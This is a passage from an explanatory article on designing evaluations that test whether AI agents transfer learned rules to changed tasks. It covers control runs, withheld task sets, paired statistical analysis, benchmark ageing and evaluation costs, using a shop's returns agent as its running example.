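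The shop's website could get new colours, the button for accepting a return could move into a menu, or the time limit could change. Luo and colleagues suggest changing one of these at a time, then several at once. An agent may handle each change separately but not the combination. Suppose it scores 80% on the original tasks, 76% with new colours and 74% with the new menu. If the two losses added up, it would score 70% with both changes. A score of 50% would mean that each change makes the other more harmful, perhaps because the agent needed the familiar colours to find the menu.

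Timing can affect scores more than any change to the rules. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck in which GPT-6 Astra passed 75% of 100 small games when each game paused while the model was thinking, but only 9% when the games kept running. Luo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which letting the games run reversed the ranking of two models. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.1 to 17.6 points, while a much smaller model trained on gameplay fell only from 33.9 to 29.5. An evaluator who introduces new rules and a running clock together can't tell which one caused a drop in scores.

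The evaluator also has to decide how much the agent may practise on the changed tasks, because extra attempts can greatly raise a score. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) cites results for AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which solved almost no problems on its first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. The agent should therefore get the same number of attempts and the same feedback on the original and changed tasks, and the evaluator should report first-attempt scores separately.

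An evaluator can track an agent's progress without teaching it anything. In *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), where agents work on each task for at least 12 hours, software scores the unfinished work at fixed intervals and hides the scores from the agent. WorldTest separates exploration from testing for a similar reason.

### Comparison runs

A language model may have learned the rule in training, since many shops accept returns for 30 days. The agent could then do well without learning anything from its practice. The evaluator can check this by running the same agent without the practice requests, as a no-rule control like the one in ICLWorld. If the agent still scores 90%, the practice contributed little to its 95% score.

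The evaluator can also use several versions of the rule, as ICLWorld does. One copy of the agent could train on the 30-day rule, another on a limit of 17 days from delivery, and a third on a limit of 30 days from the order. All three would then decide the same requests.

If the agent improves over repeated attempts, the evaluation also needs a same-instance control, as in Learn2Play Bench. One copy of the agent handles the same ten requests repeatedly, while another copy gets new requests each time.

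It is harder to make sure the original and changed tasks are equally difficult. Before releasing ICLWorld, Liu and colleagues had a person complete every version of every task through the interface the agents use. This showed that each version was solvable and that the scoring program accepted a correct solution, but not that the versions were equally hard. To compare difficulty, an evaluator could measure how often people succeed at each version, or use a search program to count the moves each version needs.

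Neither measure is perfect. A search program may rate two pages as equally easy even though one has tiny buttons, and people may struggle with changes that do not affect an agent. In one case, meaningless textures slowed people down but not the trained agent. The most useful comparison is often with the same agent after telling it the rule. Knowing the rule does not change how well it perceives or acts, so if it still does worse on the changed tasks, they are probably harder to carry out.

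All these runs need the same harness. Kapoor and colleagues found that the order of the tasks can affect a score. WebArena includes a copy of Reddit that limits how often a user can post, so an agent that does the posting tasks one after another is more likely to fail. Resetting the website between tasks would prevent this. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some agent developers had left out a few tasks or marked some failures as successes. Scoring every agent with the same program avoids such differences, and the checklist by Zhu, Jin and colleagues helps find faults in that program.

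Luo and colleagues list what others need to know to repeat an evaluation: the versions of the model and the environment, the prompts, what the agent could observe and do, its tools, the random settings, and how many attempts it had. For a transfer test, the evaluator should also report what the agent could remember from practice.

### What to withhold

Changed tasks are most informative if neither the agent nor its developers have prepared for them. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the withheld tasks should differ from those available for practice. They distinguish four levels of generality. The last column shows how many of the 17 benchmarks they examined in 2024 had a suitable set of withheld material.

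| Level | What to withhold | Example for the shop's agent | Benchmarks that did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific: one task in familiar conditions | New examples of the same kind | New return requests | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific: one task in changing conditions | Examples from different conditions | Return requests on a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general: any task in one field | Whole tasks | Changing a delivery address | 1 of 8 |
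| General-purpose: tasks in different fields | Whole fields | Controlling a robot | 0 of 2 |

Kapoor and colleagues counted a benchmark as having a suitable set of withheld tasks even if its designers only intended to add one. Even so, 12 of the 17 benchmarks fell short, including seven with no withheld tasks and no stated plan to add any. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level of generality the designers had in mind. Stating the level would also make clear what a good score means.

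The agent STeP shows what can happen when a benchmark withholds no tasks. In 2024 it led WebArena with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written procedures for WebArena's tasks. To open a Reddit user's profile, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address, which would fail if the site changed its address format. Withholding redesigned copies of WebArena's websites would have tested whether STeP still worked after such changes. A test of whether it could use the web in general would have required withholding entirely different websites, where none of its procedures would have worked.

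*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of what an agent can do, which has five degrees of generality, from mastering a single task to performing every human cognitive task. Kapoor and colleagues' levels instead specify what an evaluator has to withhold to test how general an agent is. Testing the shop's agent only on new return requests could not show that it is above the lowest of the five degrees, at which an agent cannot transfer its skill even to closely related tasks.

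Material withheld from the training of one part of an agent may have been used to train another. Luo and colleagues report that the developers of SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games, tested it on games they had left out when training it to act, but had already used images from some of those games to train its visual system. The developers had kept Goat Simulator 3 out of both kinds of training, so success in that game was stronger evidence of transfer.

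### How many tasks are enough

Suppose an agent solves 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the changed ones. If the two sets contain *n* separate tasks each, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is approximately

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

where *p*₁ is 0.8 and *p*₂ is 0.6. With 25 tasks in each set, the fall is 20 points plus or minus 25, so the agent may really be 45 points worse on the changed tasks or 5 points better. With 100 tasks in each set, it is 20 plus or minus 12, which is good evidence of a real fall.

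That fall may still have nothing to do with the rule, because the changed tasks may be harder. Suppose the evaluator tells another copy of the agent the rule, and this copy scores 90% on the original tasks and 80% on the changed ones. It lost 10 points although it knew the rule, so the evaluator subtracts them:

(80 − 60) − (90 − 80) = 10 points

All four scores are uncertain, and with 100 separate tasks per score, the result is 10 points plus or minus 16. The evaluator can be confident that the agent does worse on the changed tasks, but not that this is because it failed to learn the rule. If the scores stayed the same, ruling out a difference of zero would take about 250 tasks per score. The subtraction also assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both copies' scores by the same number of points, which becomes doubtful when a score is close to 0% or 100%.

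Pairing the tasks makes the comparison more precise. The evaluator writes an original and a changed version of each of 100 tasks and gives the agent both, clearing its memory in between. The results might be:

| | Solves the changed version | Fails the changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the original | 58 | 22 |
| Fails the original | 2 | 18 |

The agent again scores 80% and 60%, but only the 24 tasks with different results contribute to the fall. The standard error of the fall is √((0.22 + 0.02 − 0.20²)/100), or 4.5 points, so the fall is now 20 plus or minus 9 points. Without pairing, the same precision would require about 200 tasks in each set. Pairing helps because some tasks are easy in both versions and others are hard in both, and comparing the two versions of each task removes this variation. Pairing would not improve precision if success on one version were unrelated to success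 on the other.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating differences question by question when comparing two models. The same method works for one agent on two versions of a task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Wang that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than unpaired analysis.

A large set of tasks can provide less evidence than its size suggests if the tasks resemble each other. Suppose software makes 100 original and 100 changed tasks from ten templates, and in each set the agent solves either all the tasks from a template or none. The evaluator then has effectively ten observations in each set, and the unpaired interval grows from plus or minus 12 points to plus or minus 39. *evalci* (2026) notes that standard errors can more than triple once an analysis allows for repeated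 results from the same item. One remedy is to estimate the error by repeatedly drawing whole groups of related tasks at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with rephrased questions, drawing each question with all its variants. For the shop, the evaluator would draw each template with all its tasks.

Running the same tasks several times is worthwhile, though it does not make up for having few tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues ran published agents five times, many of the published scores were higher than the best of the five runs. An evaluator can also run the agent twice on the unchanged tasks and compare the results as if one set had changed. A clear difference would point to a fault in the procedure, because identical tasks require no transfer.

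Testing many changes makes false positives more likely. If an evaluator tests 20 changes that have no effect and calculates a 95% interval for each, about one will seem to have an effect by chance. When Liu and colleagues compared written rules with videos across several models and kinds of task, they used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

### What a failure or a success can mean

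Even a large, precisely measured drop in score can have several causes, and so can a success. The table lists further tests that can distinguish these causes.

| Result on the changed task | Possible explanation | Further test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The task is harder to carry out | Tell the agent the rule | It still fails |
| Failure | The agent lost what it had learned | Put the record of its practice back into its input | It now succeeds |
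| Failure | The prompt misled it | Use a neutral prompt for both versions | The fall disappears |
| Success | Training had already covered the variant | Run the agent without the practice | It succeeds anyway |
| Success | The agent learned the rule again during the test | Score its first decisions, before any feedback | They are no better than a beginner's |
| Success | A different shortcut still works | Make a change that breaks this shortcut | It fails |

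An agent that fails even after being told the rule may have trouble applying it, and may also have failed to learn it from practice. The multiple-choice questions in ICLWorld can help test whether the agent learned the rule, since they do not require the agent to apply it in the task.

Restoring the record of practice is similarly ambiguous, because the agent may be recovering a rule it once knew or working the rule out for the first time. The evaluator can check for lost memory by giving the agent an original task at the same point in the test. If the agent now fails that task too, its failure on the changed task is not due to the change.

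A prompt can mislead an agent without containing anything false. For example, the shop might shorten its limit to 14 days but leave in place an old instruction to handle requests "as usual". Adding a warning that the rules may have changed would fix this, but it would also hint at the change. The evaluator should add the same warning to the runs in which nothing changes, to see whether it makes the agent abandon rules that still hold.

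Luo and colleagues report that part of the models' performance on SpireBench came from prior knowledge of Slay the Spire, which they showed by renaming all the game's terms.

An evaluator can test whether practice helped at all by comparing practised agents with beginners on the new task. MC-EvoBench, another benchmark that Luo and colleagues describe, does this in Minecraft. Agents could carry one specified product of their experience into a new world, and all had the same number of steps there. Over five runs, experience from a related world brought no reliable benefit. However, agents that got stuck early never reached the later stages, where experience might have helped.

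If the shop's agent passes every test in the table of changes and the agent without practice does not, the evaluator can conclude that the shop's agent learned something about delivery dates that holds across those products, layouts and limits. This conclusion applies only to that harness and those kinds of change, so it does not cover a request for a missing parcel, which has no delivery date. Conclusions from a failure are just as limited. An agent that fails only when the menu moves may still have learned the return rule, and the shop could use that agent until the next redesign.

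### How benchmarks age

A transfer test becomes less informative after publication because developers can train on its variants, and a public generator gives them as many as they like. An agent trained on many different time limits may have learned to look up the limit and apply it, but its score no longer shows how it would handle a kind of change its developers did not expect.

Withholding individual tasks is therefore not enough. If the public tasks vary products and layouts, the private ones should also include a kind of change that the public ones lack, such as deliveries in several parcels. However, keeping tasks private prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. *EdgeBench* compromises by publishing 51 of its 134 tasks and the evaluation software.

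An older model can help to measure ageing if its training ended before the benchmark appeared. Suppose it scores 50% on the published tasks and 48% on newly written ones, while a recent model scores 80% and 62%. The older model's drop suggests that the new tasks are about 2 points harder. The recent model drops 18 points, and an obvious explanation for the other 16 is exposure to the published tasks. This comparison subtracts one drop from another, as with the agent that knew the rule, so it needs just as many tasks.

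Benchmarks also become outdated as the world changes. The shop may redesign its website every year, and an agent that passed last year's test may fail on the new site. Kapoor and colleagues suggest collecting the changes that real websites make and adding them to the withheld set.

### Costs and objections

The full procedure could cost up to $28,800 for one agent. Three changes give eight combinations, and testing each with three versions of the rule, 100 tasks and three runs per task takes 7,200 runs. The estimate assumes a limit of $4 a run, which the developers of the coding agent SWE-Agent set for themselves. An evaluator can start with a smaller test of the original, each change alone and all three together. With one version of the rule and one run per task, this takes 500 runs and costs at most $2,000. The evaluator can then spend the rest of the budget on whichever change lowered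 the score.

A more fundamental objection is that invented rules do not represent real work. Employers usually want an agent to use what it already knows, and an agent that struggles in a world where keys do not open doors may still be excellent at office work. But agents may solve familiar tasks from memory rather than by learning. According to *EdgeBench*, they usually do this on short tasks, which is one reason its tasks are so long. Arbitrary but realistic rules are a good compromise, and every company has some, such as how to name files or who approves which expenses. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest testing the leading agents on the real tasks that a benchmark imitates, for example by having them shop on Amazon as well as on a simulated shopping site.

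Some users do not need transfer. A company that wants the same 20 reports every month may reasonably prefer an agent with a fixed procedure for each. Kapoor and colleagues accept this for STeP, whose developers wanted to complete fixed tasks they knew in advance. They also distinguish evaluations that help researchers understand a model from those that help a customer choose a product. A customer needs to know the cost and the success rate in conditions like their own.

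Benchmark conditions that seem close to real use can still mislead a customer. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, gives a model all the questions about a novel at once, whereas people would normally ask them one at a time. Kapoor and colleagues compared putting the whole novel into the model's input with retrieving only the relevant passages, and found the two methods about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much as including the whole novel when the questions came all at once, but less than a twentieth as much when they came one at a time.

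A company with fixed tasks should therefore run its own 20 reports many times, because even an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete only about 74% of reports that take 30 steps. The company also needs to know which parts of its systems are likely to change. If its supplier redesigns the accounting software every spring, the agent must at least pass a test with a changed layout, even though the reports stay the same.
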